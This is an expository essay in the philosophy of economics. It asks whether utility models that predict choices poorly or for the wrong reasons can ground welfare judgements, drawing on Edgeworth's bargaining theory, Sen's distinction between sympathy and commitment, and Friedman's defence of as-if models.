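# Whether inaccurate predictive models of choice can support conclusions about welfare

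## Three jobs a utility function can do

A utility function ranks options by assigning each one a number, with higher numbers for higher-ranked options. Economists use utility functions to predict what people will buy, how much they will save and which risks they will take. They usually model people as choosing the option with the highest number, though they grant that people don't actually do this. Many economists also use the same function to judge which policy would most improve people's welfare, meaning how well their lives go for them. Economists and philosophers have long asked whether a model that misdescribes how people choose can support conclusions about their welfare. Computer scientists face the same question in inverse reinforcement learning, where they infer an agent's goals from its behavior.

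The word "utility" lends itself to the double use because it has had two meanings. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, used it to mean the property by which an object "tends to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness" (quoted in Broome 1991, *Utility*). Modern economic theory defines utility by preference, without reference to happiness.

### From choices to numbers

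The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. Such preferences must meet two conditions to form an ordering. Completeness requires the traveller to rank one holiday above the other, or rank them equally, for every pair. Transitivity requires, for example, that a traveller who ranks Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as high as Amsterdam, also ranks Cardiff at least as high as Amsterdam.

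For any finite menu, a utility function that matches the preferences exists exactly when both conditions hold. Here it could assign 1 to Amsterdam, 2 to Bangkok and 3 to Cardiff, or 1, 2 and 300, because only the order matters at this stage. If the traveller also preferred Amsterdam to Cardiff, no utility function would match, because Amsterdam's number would have to be higher than Cardiff's, Cardiff's higher than Bangkok's, and Bangkok's higher than Amsterdam's.

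An observer who cannot question the traveller can still infer the ordering from choices, by offering the full menu and then each pair. If the traveller takes Cardiff whenever it is available, and Bangkok when the only alternative is Amsterdam, the order is Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam. This works only if the choices are consistent. A traveller who takes Cardiff from the full menu but Bangkok once Amsterdam is removed has reversed the order of Cardiff and Bangkok. Economists exclude such reversals with a condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference. People can violate it for good reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, a polite guest declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange.

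A revealed preference is a preference that an observer attributes to a person based only on what the person chooses. The idea goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to rebuild the theory of consumer demand on choices, without reference to mental states. This changes what the conditions above mean. If preferring Cardiff just means choosing it, completeness holds automatically, because the traveller has to choose something. But completeness is a substantial assumption if preferring Cardiff means judging it to be better, because the traveller may not have formed a judgement.

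### Adding risk

To compare gambles, we need numbers whose gaps are meaningful, not just their order. On the scale 1, 2, 3, an even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff averages 2, the same as Bangkok. On the scale 1, 2, 300, which represents the same ordering, the gamble averages 150.5, far above Bangkok's 2.

Expected utility theory ranks risky options by the probability-weighted average utility of their outcomes. For a lottery L that yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

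EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

We can find the traveller's utilities by setting Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then offering a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam. We adjust the odds until the traveller is indifferent. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, the lottery's expected utility is (3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) = 3/4, so Bangkok's utility is also 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would work equally well. On both scales, though, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

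John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 which preferences this formula can represent. Besides completeness and transitivity, their theorem assumes two conditions on preferences between lotteries. Continuity requires that, for any three ranked options, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence requires that mixing the same third option into two lotteries, with the same probability, does not change their ranking.

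### Predicting, setting a standard and measuring welfare

One job of a utility function is to predict unknown choices from known ones. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) describes how economists do this. They assume a family of functions, estimate the parameters from the menus on which they have data, and then compute the highest-scoring option on other menus. An economist who has assigned Bangkok a utility of 3/4 can predict that the traveller will give up Bangkok for an 80 per cent chance of Cardiff but not for a 70 per cent chance. The economist can then check the prediction against what the traveller chooses.

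The same formula can also serve as a standard of rational choice. A traveller with the circular preferences described above would pay a small fee to exchange a ticket to Amsterdam for one to Bangkok, another to exchange that for one to Cardiff, and a third to get the Amsterdam ticket back, ending with less money and nothing gained. Decision theorists take this as a reason to have transitive preferences, whether or not people have them.

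A puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s shows the difference between using a utility function to predict choices and using it as a standard for them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, one of 100 numbered tickets decides the prize. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. They then choose between a gamble that pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and one that pays $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest. Many take the certain sum in the first choice and the $2,500 gamble in the second. No utility function fits both choices, because once the 66 tickets that pay the same under either option cancel out, the first choice requires 0.34u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

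These choices are errors in the theory if it is used to forecast, but if it is used as a standard they may be mistakes by the choosers, although many people see nothing irrational in them. Economists have treated expected utility theory as descriptive, normative or both since early in its history, according to *The normative decision theory in economics*, so it is often unclear which interpretation a given writer would accept.

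Measuring welfare is another job. When economists evaluate policies, they often write the value of a state of affairs as a function of everyone's utilities, in the simplest case their sum. Utility then has to stand for how well off each person is. Broome argues in *Lessons from economics* that economists came to read utility this way because they use the word for both a representation of preferences and a person's good. Kenneth Arrow had already pointed out in 1951 that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives their scale no special ethical significance. One could describe the same behaviour by squaring every number on the scale and saying that the person maximises the expected square root of the new numbers.

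Squaring the traveller's numbers gives 0, 9/16 and 1, and this change of scale can reverse the ranking of two programmes. Suppose three people share the traveller's preferences, and suppose also that their numbers are comparable, which their choices can't establish. One programme moves one person from Amsterdam to Bangkok, and another moves two people from Bangkok to Cardiff. On the original scale the first programme adds 0.75 and the second 0.5. On the squared scale the first adds about 0.56 and the second about 0.88, so the second is now better. The original scale implies that the travellers are indifferent to risks to their own welfare, and the squared scale implies that they are averse to them, but both scales fit every choice these people would make, including choices between gambles.

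John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, took the opposite view. He held that the von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers reflect how much importance people attach to their various needs, and so belong in ethics. Broome thinks this argument wrongly relies on the meaning of the word "utility", but grants that Harsanyi's own work contained the material for a much better one. Even so, treating the numbers as measures of welfare requires an argument other than the theorem.

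### The inference from prediction to welfare

Much policy analysis passes from the predictive job to the welfare job without a stop. Economists nearly always assume that revealed preferences match people's true interests, and they base policy recommendations on them, as Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, observe. Cost-benefit analysis takes the same route. It measures welfare by the satisfaction of preferences and takes what people are willing to pay as the sign of what they prefer, a practice that Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, examine. Written out, the reasoning runs:

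1. The model predicts what people choose.
2. The model's utility function represents their preferences.
3. Satisfying those preferences makes people better off.
4. Therefore the policy that scores higher on the utility function is better for them.

A government might be deciding whether to subsidise flights to Bangkok or to Cardiff. If its model correctly predicts that travellers will choose Cardiff when the fares are equal, it might conclude that the Cardiff subsidy would do them more good. But two travellers could both choose Cardiff every year for different reasons. One loves the place, while the other would have a far better time in Bangkok but goes to Cardiff out of duty to an elderly relative. The same utility function predicts both travellers' choices perfectly, and more correct predictions would not distinguish them. Amartya Sen argued in 1977 that people choose out of commitment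 to moral rules, traditions and other people, as well as out of concern for themselves. Premise 3 could therefore be false even if the model predicted every choice correctly.

Premise 2 has two readings. If "preferences" means revealed preferences, a function that fits all of a person's choices automatically represents their preferences, and premise 2 adds nothing to premise 1. Premise 3 then needs an explanation of why acting in a certain pattern should be good for the person who does it. If "preferences" means judgements about what is better, premise 3 is more plausible, since people often know what is good for them, but choices alone no longer establish premise 2. In Beck's example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. An observer who ignores that belief will conclude that Sam likes wasabi.

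In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, Thoma (2020) argues that the approach survives the objection from beliefs, and accepts that economists should describe the options as the chooser sees them. Described that way, Sam chose avocado cream. This may well save the theory of choice, but it helps less with inferring welfare, because a policy that supplies more of what Sam ate would supply wasabi.

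Predictive success has some bearing on premise 2 on its second reading. A model that keeps forecasting correctly in new settings may do so because it correctly represents what people care about. But its success supports that explanation only if models that attribute different concerns to people forecast worse, which the model's own record cannot show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the blunter conclusion that preference cannot be tied strongly to both choice and welfare at the same time, although the inference requires both ties.

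### Three ways a model can be inaccurate

A model of choice may be inaccurate in the sense that it predicts the wrong choices. For example, Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25 and 43 per cent had enrolled six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled everyone who did not opt out, the figure was between 86 and 96 per cent. A model in which employees simply weigh the costs and benefits of saving, and a form takes a few minutes to fill in, would predict hardly any change. An adviser who relied on it would compare policies using the wrong enrolment rates. Adding a term for the pull of the default could correct the predictions, but it would not show whether the extra savers were better off.

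A model may also predict choices correctly but get the mechanism behind them wrong. Beshears and colleagues note that households with a low savings rate may care little about the future and correctly foresee their medical bills, or they may care a good deal about the future and underestimate those bills. A policy that pushed such households to save more would override a considered plan in the first case and correct a mistake in the second.

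How much a wrong mechanism matters depends on what a theory is for. Instrumentalists judge a theory by its usefulness, chiefly in prediction, and not by the truth of its assumptions. Realists think a theory should describe the world truly, or nearly so, including its unobservable causes. Milton Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions made the instrumentalist attitude familiar in economics. *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* (Moscati 2021) traces the dispute over whether preferences are mental states or patterns of choice to the same division. For an instrumentalist who only wants to forecast, the two stories about the households are equally good as long as they forecast equally well. But a theory that cannot distinguish the stories is a poor tool for deciding whether the households need help, by the instrumentalist's own standard of usefulness.

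Finally, a model can be right about a choice and its causes while the analyst combines it with a wrong account of welfare. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a choice, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain it brings. They describe a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives a painful electric shock. Each morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters. A model that assigns the toasters equal utility predicts the patient's behaviour correctly, and for the correct reason, but it would be wrong to infer that both toasters are equally good for the patient's welfare.

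People with ordinary memories can make a milder form of the same error. In an experiment with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer in a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, though for many patients less painful than what came before it, and those who had it remembered the whole procedure as less bad. People generally choose to repeat the episode they remember more favourably, so a sound model of their choices would rank the longer procedure higher, even though it contains more discomfort. Kahneman and colleagues claim only that experience matters where a separate value judgement makes it the relevant criterion. A realist with a complete and true psychology of the patients would also need such a judgement.

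## Edgeworth's first principle and the conclusions he drew from it

Francis Ysidro Edgeworth built a theory of bargaining on an account of human motives that he thought false of most people. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), he took it as the first principle of economics that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest". Later in the book, he described the typical person of his century as "for the most part an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian". He held that people are better off the more pleasure they have, a standard of welfare that did not come from his theory of choice. We can therefore ask which of his welfare conclusions depend on the false principle.

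Edgeworth used the term "impure egoist" for someone who, in a calm moment, gives other people's happiness a fraction of the weight they give their own. This fraction falls with social distance, and the first principle sets it to zero. Edgeworth applied the principle to two kinds of action, war and contract. In war, people act without the consent of the others affected, as a general does, or a dealer who undercuts a rival. In contract, they act with that consent.

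### The contract curve

Edgeworth wanted to know what two self-interested people would agree to. In his example Robinson Crusoe bargains with Friday over wages and labour. If both would prefer some other arrangement, they will move to it. They stop only when any further change that pleases one displeases the other. Edgeworth called such a stopping point a settlement, and the line of all settlements the contract curve. If P is one person's pleasure, Π is the other's, and x and y are the two quantities they bargain over, points on the curve satisfy

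(dP/dx)(dΠ/dy) − (dP/dy)(dΠ/dx) = 0

This means that both people would give up one quantity for the other at the same rate, so no small exchange can benefit both.

Suppose Ada and Ben divide one unit of bread and one unit of wine. Ada gets x of the bread and y of the wine, and her pleasure is P = ln x + ln y. Ben gets the rest, and his pleasure is Π = ln(1 − x) + ln(1 − y). With logarithms, each extra amount of a good adds less pleasure than the one before, as Edgeworth assumed. The values are negative because the shares are less than one, but only the differences matter. The condition then reduces to x = y. If Ada had 0.8 of the bread and 0.2 of the wine, both could gain by swapping some of her bread for some of his wine. Once she has the same share s of both goods, she can gain only if Ben loses, and economists call such a division efficient. For pure egoists the contract curve contains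 every s between 0 and 1, so a split that gives Ada 0.9 of everything is as efficient as an equal one.

People who can refuse to trade will not accept every point on the curve. If Ada starts with 0.8 of the bread and 0.2 of the wine, she is as well off as she would be with 0.4 of each, because 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.4. She will reject any s below 0.4, and Ben, who starts with the rest, will reject any s above 0.6. Self-interest does not determine where they end up between those limits, so Edgeworth called such a contract indeterminate. He thought its characteristic evil was deadlock, and added that it encourages people to lie about the worst terms they would accept.

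### How competition narrows the range

Competition reduces the indeterminacy. Suppose a second Ada and a second Ben arrive, with the same goods and tastes as the first pair, and everyone settles at s = 0.4, the best point for the Bens. One Ben can abandon the other and trade with both Adas. Together these three own 1.8 units of bread and 1.2 of wine, enough to make all three better off than at s = 0.4. The other Ben, "left out in the cold", has to offer the Adas better terms to trade with them again.

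Such side deals stop benefiting the people who make them at about s = 0.47. If everyone starts at the point that is best for the Adas, the same process stops at about 0.53. With ten Adas and ten Bens, the range narrows to about 0.495 to 0.505. As the numbers of Adas and Bens grow without limit, the range shrinks to 0.5, the split that a competitive market would reach, with bread and wine exchanging one for one.

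Economists now call the set of surviving agreements the core. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) gives three conditions for an agreement to be in the core: nobody can gain without someone else losing, nobody is worse off than without trade, and no group could do better by trading only among its own members. Edgeworth showed that, under certain general assumptions, every competitive equilibrium is in the core, and the core shrinks towards the competitive equilibria as the number of traders of each type increases.

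Sen points out that this is a modest achievement in terms of welfare, because people who start with little may end with little. Suppose Ada starts with 0.9 of the bread and 0.9 of the wine. No trade can benefit both her and Ben, so they don't trade, and adding more Adas and Bens with the same holdings changes nothing. Ben is left with a tenth of the bread and wine, even though the outcome is efficient, in the core and a competitive equilibrium.

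### From bargaining to the greatest total pleasure

Edgeworth expected competition to become less perfect as trade unions and cooperative associations spread, because contracts become more indeterminate with fewer independent bargainers. He saw the same indeterminacy in politics and between nations, classes and sexes. People would need a principle for choosing among the possible settlements. He concluded that "competition requires to be supplemented by arbitration", and that arbitration should aim at the greatest total utility of the parties.

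Edgeworth starts from the fact that the arrangement with the greatest total pleasure always lies on the contract curve, because if one party could gain without the other losing, the total could still rise. Other principles of division do not guarantee this. An employer and a worker who divided their product equally, on a dogma of equality, might find that they both preferred another arrangement, and would then abandon the equal one.

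Edgeworth then considered two parties who know the possible settlements but have no principle for choosing among them. Each might think that one settlement is about as likely as another, and both might prefer the certainty of the utilitarian arrangement to the gamble of an unknown settlement. In the example, if every s between 0 and 1 is equally likely, Ada and Ben each get an average pleasure of −2, while an equal split gives each of them 2 ln 0.5, or about −1.39. Two egoists who judge gambles by their average pleasure would therefore both accept the equal split, which also has the greatest total pleasure.

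The argument depends on the equal chances. If Ada already owns 0.9 of everything, she isn't facing a gamble and has no selfish reason to accept half. More generally, Baccini (2025) argues in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* that self-interested people will not agree to the utilitarian arrangement if it leaves one of them worse off than before they bargained. Baccini also disputes the common reading that Edgeworth wanted an outside authority to impose the arrangement. In labour debates at the time, "arbitration" often meant a principle that the parties could use to negotiate. If Baccini is right, the difficulty is greater, because negotiation requires Ada's consent, whereas an outside authority could overrule her.

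Edgeworth seems to have seen that self-interest would not be enough. He recommended the utilitarian settlement partly because it satisfies "the sympathy (such as it is) of each with all", and he said in a footnote that he was assuming a slight deviation from "economic man". His main welfare conclusion therefore relied on a motive that his first principle excludes.

Edgeworth also concluded that we should be biased towards "a more conservative caution in reform". Sen attributes this caution to what Edgeworth had shown about competition, but in the book it comes at the end of a separate part on utilitarian ethics. There Edgeworth makes almost no use of the contract curve, and argues instead that the existing privileges of class and sex broadly match differences in people's capacity for pleasure. The argument depends on those differences being real, and Edgeworth conceded that some of his applications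 relied on "supposed, rather than ascertained, differences of capacity". Baccini concludes that the system used the apparent neutrality of science to justify existing hierarchies, an objection that would hold even if everyone were a perfect egoist.

### Pleasure as a separate standard

Edgeworth needed a unit to add up pleasures, and he chose the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. He counted all such increases as equal, whoever has them, and measured total pleasure by its intensity, its duration and the number of people who feel it. He imagined a "hedonimeter", a machine that would trace a person's pleasure from moment to moment as a curve. The area under the curve would be the person's happiness over the period recorded. He admitted that he could not prove that the units were equal, and compared this assumption to the rule in probability theory that we treat cases as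 equally likely when we see no difference between them.

William Stanley Jevons, a friend and neighbour who had introduced Edgeworth to economics, used pleasure to explain exchange but refused to compare one person's pleasure with another's. He wrote that "every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind" (quoted in *Economics and Ethics meet under the same umbrella*). Edgeworth replied that people's estimates of their own pleasures are uncertain too, and that more observations could make up for the greater uncertainty about other people's. That would help if the errors were random, but not if everyone misjudged other people's pleasures in the same direction. Yee, in *Edgeworth’s Mathematization of Social Well-Being*, finds that Edgeworth's earlier book of 1877 gives no explicit argument that all pleasures are comparable, only examples meant to make the claim seem plausible.

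Edgeworth's arbitrator could not choose a settlement without comparing one person's pleasure with another's. Suppose Ada gets twice as much pleasure as Ben from the same addition to her share. The total is then greatest when she has two thirds of both goods instead of half. Doubling all the numbers that measure her pleasure would change none of her choices as an egoist, so the contract curve and the core would not move. A model could therefore predict every trade between Ada and Ben without showing whether the best split gives Ada half of the goods or two thirds.

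Baccini reads Edgeworth's first principle as a deliberate simplification and finds three models of the person in his work. Edgeworth treats people as beings who turn resources into pleasure when he asks how to distribute resources, as pure egoists when he studies perfect competition, and as partly sympathetic when he studies bargaining. Choosing a model to suit the problem is instrumentalist in a loose sense. But Friedman later defended unrealistic assumptions by their record of prediction, and Edgeworth did not defend egoism that way. He had no numerical data from which to compile such a record, and he argued at length that mathematics could do without such data.

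Edgeworth was closer to a realist about pleasure. He thought it accompanied physical energy in the nervous system, and he hoped science would learn to measure it. He published his utilitarian calculus in 1879, before his economic theory, so he did not derive his standard of welfare from his model of choice. He may have used egoism as an instrumentalist would, but he did not reach his conclusions about welfare that way.

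### Why start from a premise one believes false?

Sen opened *Rational Fools* by asking why Edgeworth would choose an assumption that Edgeworth himself believed to be "fundamentally mistaken". Sen did not object to abstraction as such, since every theory simplifies.

Edgeworth thought his first principle was roughly right about war and contract. He granted that people have higher feelings, but doubted that these could "exercise an appreciable force in comparison with the impulse of self-interest" when people fight or trade. Sen replies that Edgeworth considered too few alternatives. Traders who do not aim at the happiness of all need not care only about themselves. They may also be loyal to their families, friends, communities or social classes, and such loyalties plainly affect wage negotiations. Edgeworth's own remarks also give reason to doubt his view, since he thought that sympathy already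 influenced "domestic" contracts, yet counted dealings between the sexes among those that his theory of indeterminate contract covered.

The other answer is that Edgeworth's inquiry was conditional. Philosophers had long argued about whether the pursuit of self-interest would promote the general good. Two years earlier, Herbert Spencer had concluded that general happiness comes mainly from individuals adequately pursuing their own happiness. Edgeworth gave a precise answer to a version of this question. He concluded that if people were egoists and competition were perfect, trade would lead to an outcome in the core. The correctness of that answer doesn't depend on whether people actually are egoists.

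Sen finds the same attitude in the economists Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn. They considered the claim that self-interest can produce an orderly economy, and wanted to know "not only whether it is true, but whether it could be true". Sen accepts that this question is legitimate, but also describes it as a way of avoiding the issue of what people are like. Asking only what egoists would do gives theorists no reason to revise their view of human motives.

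### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguishes two ways of caring about others, sympathy and commitment. Sympathy is concern for others that directly affects your own welfare, as when hearing that someone is being tortured makes you sick. If hearing about the torture does not make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, Sen calls your concern commitment. People who act from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for themselves.

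Sen calls action from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because sympathetic people are pleased by others' pleasure and may serve their own interests by helping. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, argues that they may still help for the other person's sake and feel better as a side effect. Peacock concludes that sympathy and commitment differ in the reason for acting, not in how much welfare the person expects from it. A volunteer might expect to enjoy an afternoon at a food bank but go because they had promised to. The choice and the expected enjoyment would be the same if the volunteer went out of sympathy, so an observer could not infer the motive from either.

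Commitment is harder than sympathy to fit into a theory that gives each person one ranking of options. John Harsanyi had allowed people two rankings, one for ethical preferences and one for personal ones. According to *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), Sen thought this was an advance, but objected that it gives no basis for choosing when the two conflict. He proposed that people also rank the rankings. Ada might usually choose by a selfish ranking and still judge that it would be morally better to choose by a more generous one. What she does can then differ from what she endorses. Revealed preference leaves no room for this difference because it defines her preferences by her choices alone, which Sen complained makes egoism true by definition.

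### Sympathy on the contract curve

Edgeworth himself worked out part of the effect in a footnote. He supposed that each party maximises P + λΠ, their own pleasure plus a fraction λ of the other's, instead of P alone. He called λ the coefficient of "effective sympathy". The contract curve then follows the same path but becomes shorter, and as λ approaches 1 it shrinks to the utilitarian point.

With the bread and wine, Ada's own pleasure is 2 ln s and Ben's is 2 ln(1 − s), so she maximises

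2 ln s + 2λ ln(1 − s)

The derivative is zero when 1/s = λ/(1 − s), which gives s = 1/(1 + λ). If Ada's share is above that, she would rather Ben had more. By the same reasoning, Ben would rather Ada had more if her share is below λ/(1 + λ). They disagree only between those limits, and that range is the new contract curve.

| λ | Ada's preferred share for herself | Share Ben prefers for Ada | Contract curve |
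|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | every s between 0 and 1 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | the equal split only |

Suppose Ada has 0.9 of both goods and λ is 0.5. If she gives Ben enough of both to reduce her share of each to two thirds, her objective rises from −2.51 to −1.91 and Ben's rises from −4.71 to −2.60. Both agree to the change, although the original split is efficient in the model of pure egoists. They will not move to an equal split, because Ada would object to having less than two thirds.

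Whether Ada is better off after the change depends on what λ stands for. Edgeworth continued to call P her own utility, and P falls from −0.21 to −0.81. She would give Ben the same amount of food whether she acted from commitment or from sympathy, in Sen's sense. If she acted from commitment, she is worse off and accepted the loss for Ben's sake. If she acted from sympathy, Ben's hunger was making her miserable, her welfare includes the term λΠ, and she is better off.

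The reading of λ can also change which split is best. Suppose Ada has a λ of 0.5 and Ben cares only about himself. If Ada's concern is commitment, total welfare is P + Π, which is greatest at an equal split. If it is sympathy, half of Ben's pleasure is also added to Ada's welfare, so the total is P + 1.5Π, which is greatest when Ada has 0.4 of the food. A utilitarian arbitrator would have to know her motive, and could not learn it from what she gave away.

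### What the theorem can say about actual people

Edgeworth's result about the core is a conditional theorem about what would happen if people were egoists and competition were perfect, so no discovery about human motives could refute it. It is still informative about the world, because it shows that an orderly economy is possible without benevolence, even if no actual economy has ever run on selfishness alone.

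A recommendation needs further premises. Suppose an adviser tells a government to leave the 0.9 split alone because no change could please both parties. That reason is true if both are egoists, and it stays true as long as Ada gives Ben's pleasure less than a ninth of the weight she gives her own. Above a ninth it is false, because Ada would then prefer a share below 0.9. If she had 0.6 of the food, the reason would stay true until the weight passed two thirds. The amount of sympathy that would make the advice wrong therefore depends on the split, so the adviser can't rely on a general impression that people in business are nearly selfish.

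Even for perfect egoists, the theorem would show only that Ben cannot gain from a move away from the 0.9 split unless Ada loses. The split could still be a bad one, because a government may think that Ben's gain matters more than Ada's loss. Edgeworth's standard implies that it does if the two have the same capacity for pleasure, since total pleasure is higher at an equal split (−2.77) than at the 0.9 split (−4.82).

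This comparison does not depend on the first principle, because it comes out the same whether Ada and Ben are selfish or act from commitment. If they are not egoists, Edgeworth can no longer predict that they will stay at 0.9 or claim that no change could please them both. He still has his reason for thinking the equal split better, but that reason rests entirely on having the right pleasure functions and a common unit for comparing their pleasures.

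## The case for judging a choice model only by its predictions

Edgeworth had no record of successful predictions to support his first principle. In 1948, Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage proposed judging a theory of choice only by its predictions. They started from the puzzle that the same people often buy insurance and gamble, which Starmer (2004) retells in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*.

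Economists had mostly believed that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A person whose utility worked this way would buy insurance but refuse even a fair bet. The economist Alfred Marshall kept this belief and concluded that people do not maximise utility when they take risks. Friedman and Savage instead kept utility maximisation and let the utility of an extra dollar fall over some ranges of wealth and rise over others.

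Suppose Cora has $10,000, and a model gives her a utility of 0 for having $5,000, 0.95 for $9,400, 1 for $10,000 and 1.6 for $15,000. She has a one-in-ten chance of a fire that would cost her $5,000, and an insurer offers to cover it for $600. Her expected utility is 0.9 without the insurance and 0.95 with it, so the model predicts that she will insure, although her average loss is only $500. In a separate choice with no fire risk, she can spend $600 on a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of leaving her with $15,000. Her expected utility with the ticket is (0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 1.6) = 1.015, compared with 1 if she keeps her $10,000, so the model predicts that she will buy it. If extra dollars had kept losing value above $10,000, the utility of $15,000 could have been at most about 1.42, and the model would have predicted that she would refuse the ticket.

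Friedman and Savage thought it natural but irrelevant to object that nobody consults a curve like this before buying a lottery ticket. They claimed only that people choose as if they knew the odds and had worked out the expected utility of each option. Economists now call this an as-if model, because it doesn't claim that people actually follow the procedure. On this view, the only test of the model is whether it predicts decisions of the relevant kind accurately enough. It doesn't matter what Cora says about her reasoning or what psychologists find out about it.

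### Balls, billiards and businesses

Friedman extended the argument to the rest of economics in "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953; reprinted with two replies in Hausman's *The Philosophy of Economics*, 2007). He began with the formula for how far a body falls in a vacuum in a given time. The formula works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather, though the air pressure is about 15 pounds per square inch in both cases. It also works less well for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, even though the air there is thinner and so closer to a vacuum. We therefore have to find out where the formula works by comparing predicted times with actual ones, rather than by asking whether the pressure is close to zero.

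Friedman's best-known example is an expert billiard player. We could predict the player's shots well by supposing that they know the mathematical formulas for the paths of the balls, judge every angle exactly by eye and calculate at lightning speed. Nobody thinks players do this, but the predictions succeed because anyone who could not reach much the same result would not be an expert. Friedman thought competition selects businesses in a similar way. Whatever managers think they are doing, firms that stray far from maximum profit tend to lose money and disappear. He therefore gave little weight to surveys in which businessmen explained how they set prices, and compared them to asking octogenarians for the secret of a long life.

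Friedman also argued that critics who want more realistic assumptions rely on prediction themselves to decide which kinds of realism matter. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market would include the colour of every trader's eyes. The critics would leave out eye colour and include the traders' costs, because costs make more difference to what traders do, but they can know this only by checking which of the two improves the predictions.

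This is a good argument against demanding realism for its own sake. Reiss (2012) goes further in *Idealization and the Aims of Economics* and defends instrumentalism as a general stance in economics. He observes that all models are false and argues that this is hard to reconcile with the realist's aim of truth, even partial or approximate truth. He also distrusts appeals to causal structure and would rather do what is possible than pursue unattainable goals. His boldest claim is that "once we have usefulness, truth is redundant". Whether truth is redundant depends on what we want to use the model for and how we can tell beforehand that it will be useful.

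### Looking at the engine

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, pointed out in 1963 that nobody had observed whether firms set the prices and quantities that maximise their profits, whereas anyone can see whether a billiard ball went in. An observer would find it as hard as the firm does to work out which prices and quantities those are. Economists believe that firms set them because they derive this from two claims about businesspeople, that they want to maximise profits and that they can calculate how. Simon thought the evidence against the second claim was overwhelming. If he was right, Friedman could not set that evidence aside by appealing to the success of the conclusion. The argument from competition doesn't help either, because nobody can identify the profit-maximisers and check that they are the ones who survive.

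Hausman objects to Friedman's reasoning in "Why Look Under the Hood?". Friedman holds that a good theory correctly predicts what economists designed it to predict. He seems to infer that checking those predictions is the only way to test a theory, so the realism of its assumptions is irrelevant. Hausman applies the same reasoning to a used car. A good used car drives safely, cheaply and comfortably, but it doesn't follow that a buyer should take it for a drive and refuse to open the bonnet. A road test shows only a tiny part of how the car will perform. A mechanic would have nothing to add if the buyer could test all of the car's future performance. Because the buyer can't, the mechanic's opinion is useful, especially when the car has broken down or the buyer wants to use it in new conditions.

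Policies often create new conditions. Suppose the lottery Cora plays has always announced the winner a week after selling the tickets, and now plans to announce it immediately. The prizes and odds stay the same, so the model predicts that she will keep buying tickets. But if she was buying them for the week of hope, she will stop. We couldn't learn this from her past purchases, which fit the model perfectly, but we might learn it by talking to her.

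Hausman thinks some false assumptions don't matter. Assuming that grain is infinitely divisible makes little difference to a theory of the grain market, just as a broken air conditioner makes little difference to a car in Alaska. He also accepts that a long record of good performance makes it less urgent to inspect a theory's assumptions.

An instrumentalist can agree with nearly all of this. The mechanic's report is useful because it helps the buyer predict how the car will run, and an economist could interview lottery players for the same reason, without caring about truth for its own sake. Hausman refutes the claim that someone who cares only about predictions can ignore the assumptions, but he does not refute Friedman's view of the aim of science, which he grants for the sake of argument.

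Friedman had conceded that assumptions can provide indirect evidence for a theory, for instance by linking it to other theories that have worked. He thought questionnaires might help explain why a prediction had failed, but considered them "almost entirely useless" for testing a theory. That seems too harsh, at least for a case like Cora's, where asking her could expose a false prediction before it is used in the lottery.

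Someone who inspects a model's assumptions should look at how people choose, not at how they think they ought to. In 1952, Friedman and Savage argued that the axioms of expected utility theory are so appealing that people probably avoid flagrant violations of them. Starmer replies that people can endorse a principle and still break it, as Savage himself did. When Savage first saw Allais's puzzle, he made the choices that no utility function fits, and on reflection he decided that one of them had been an error. Starmer also cites an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that would kill 600 people. When the options described how many would be saved, 72 per cent of participants chose to save 200 for certain over a gamble. When the options described how many would die, only 22 per cent chose the same certain outcome. Few people would defend this reversal as a matter of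 principle, so their principles are a poor guide to their choices.

### Does better psychology avoid the problem?

Many behavioural economists reject the as-if defence. They think a theory should identify the actual causes of behaviour, and that their own models do so better than expected utility theory. Moscati argues that those models are also as-if models, and so are the simpler rules of thumb that some psychologists propose instead.

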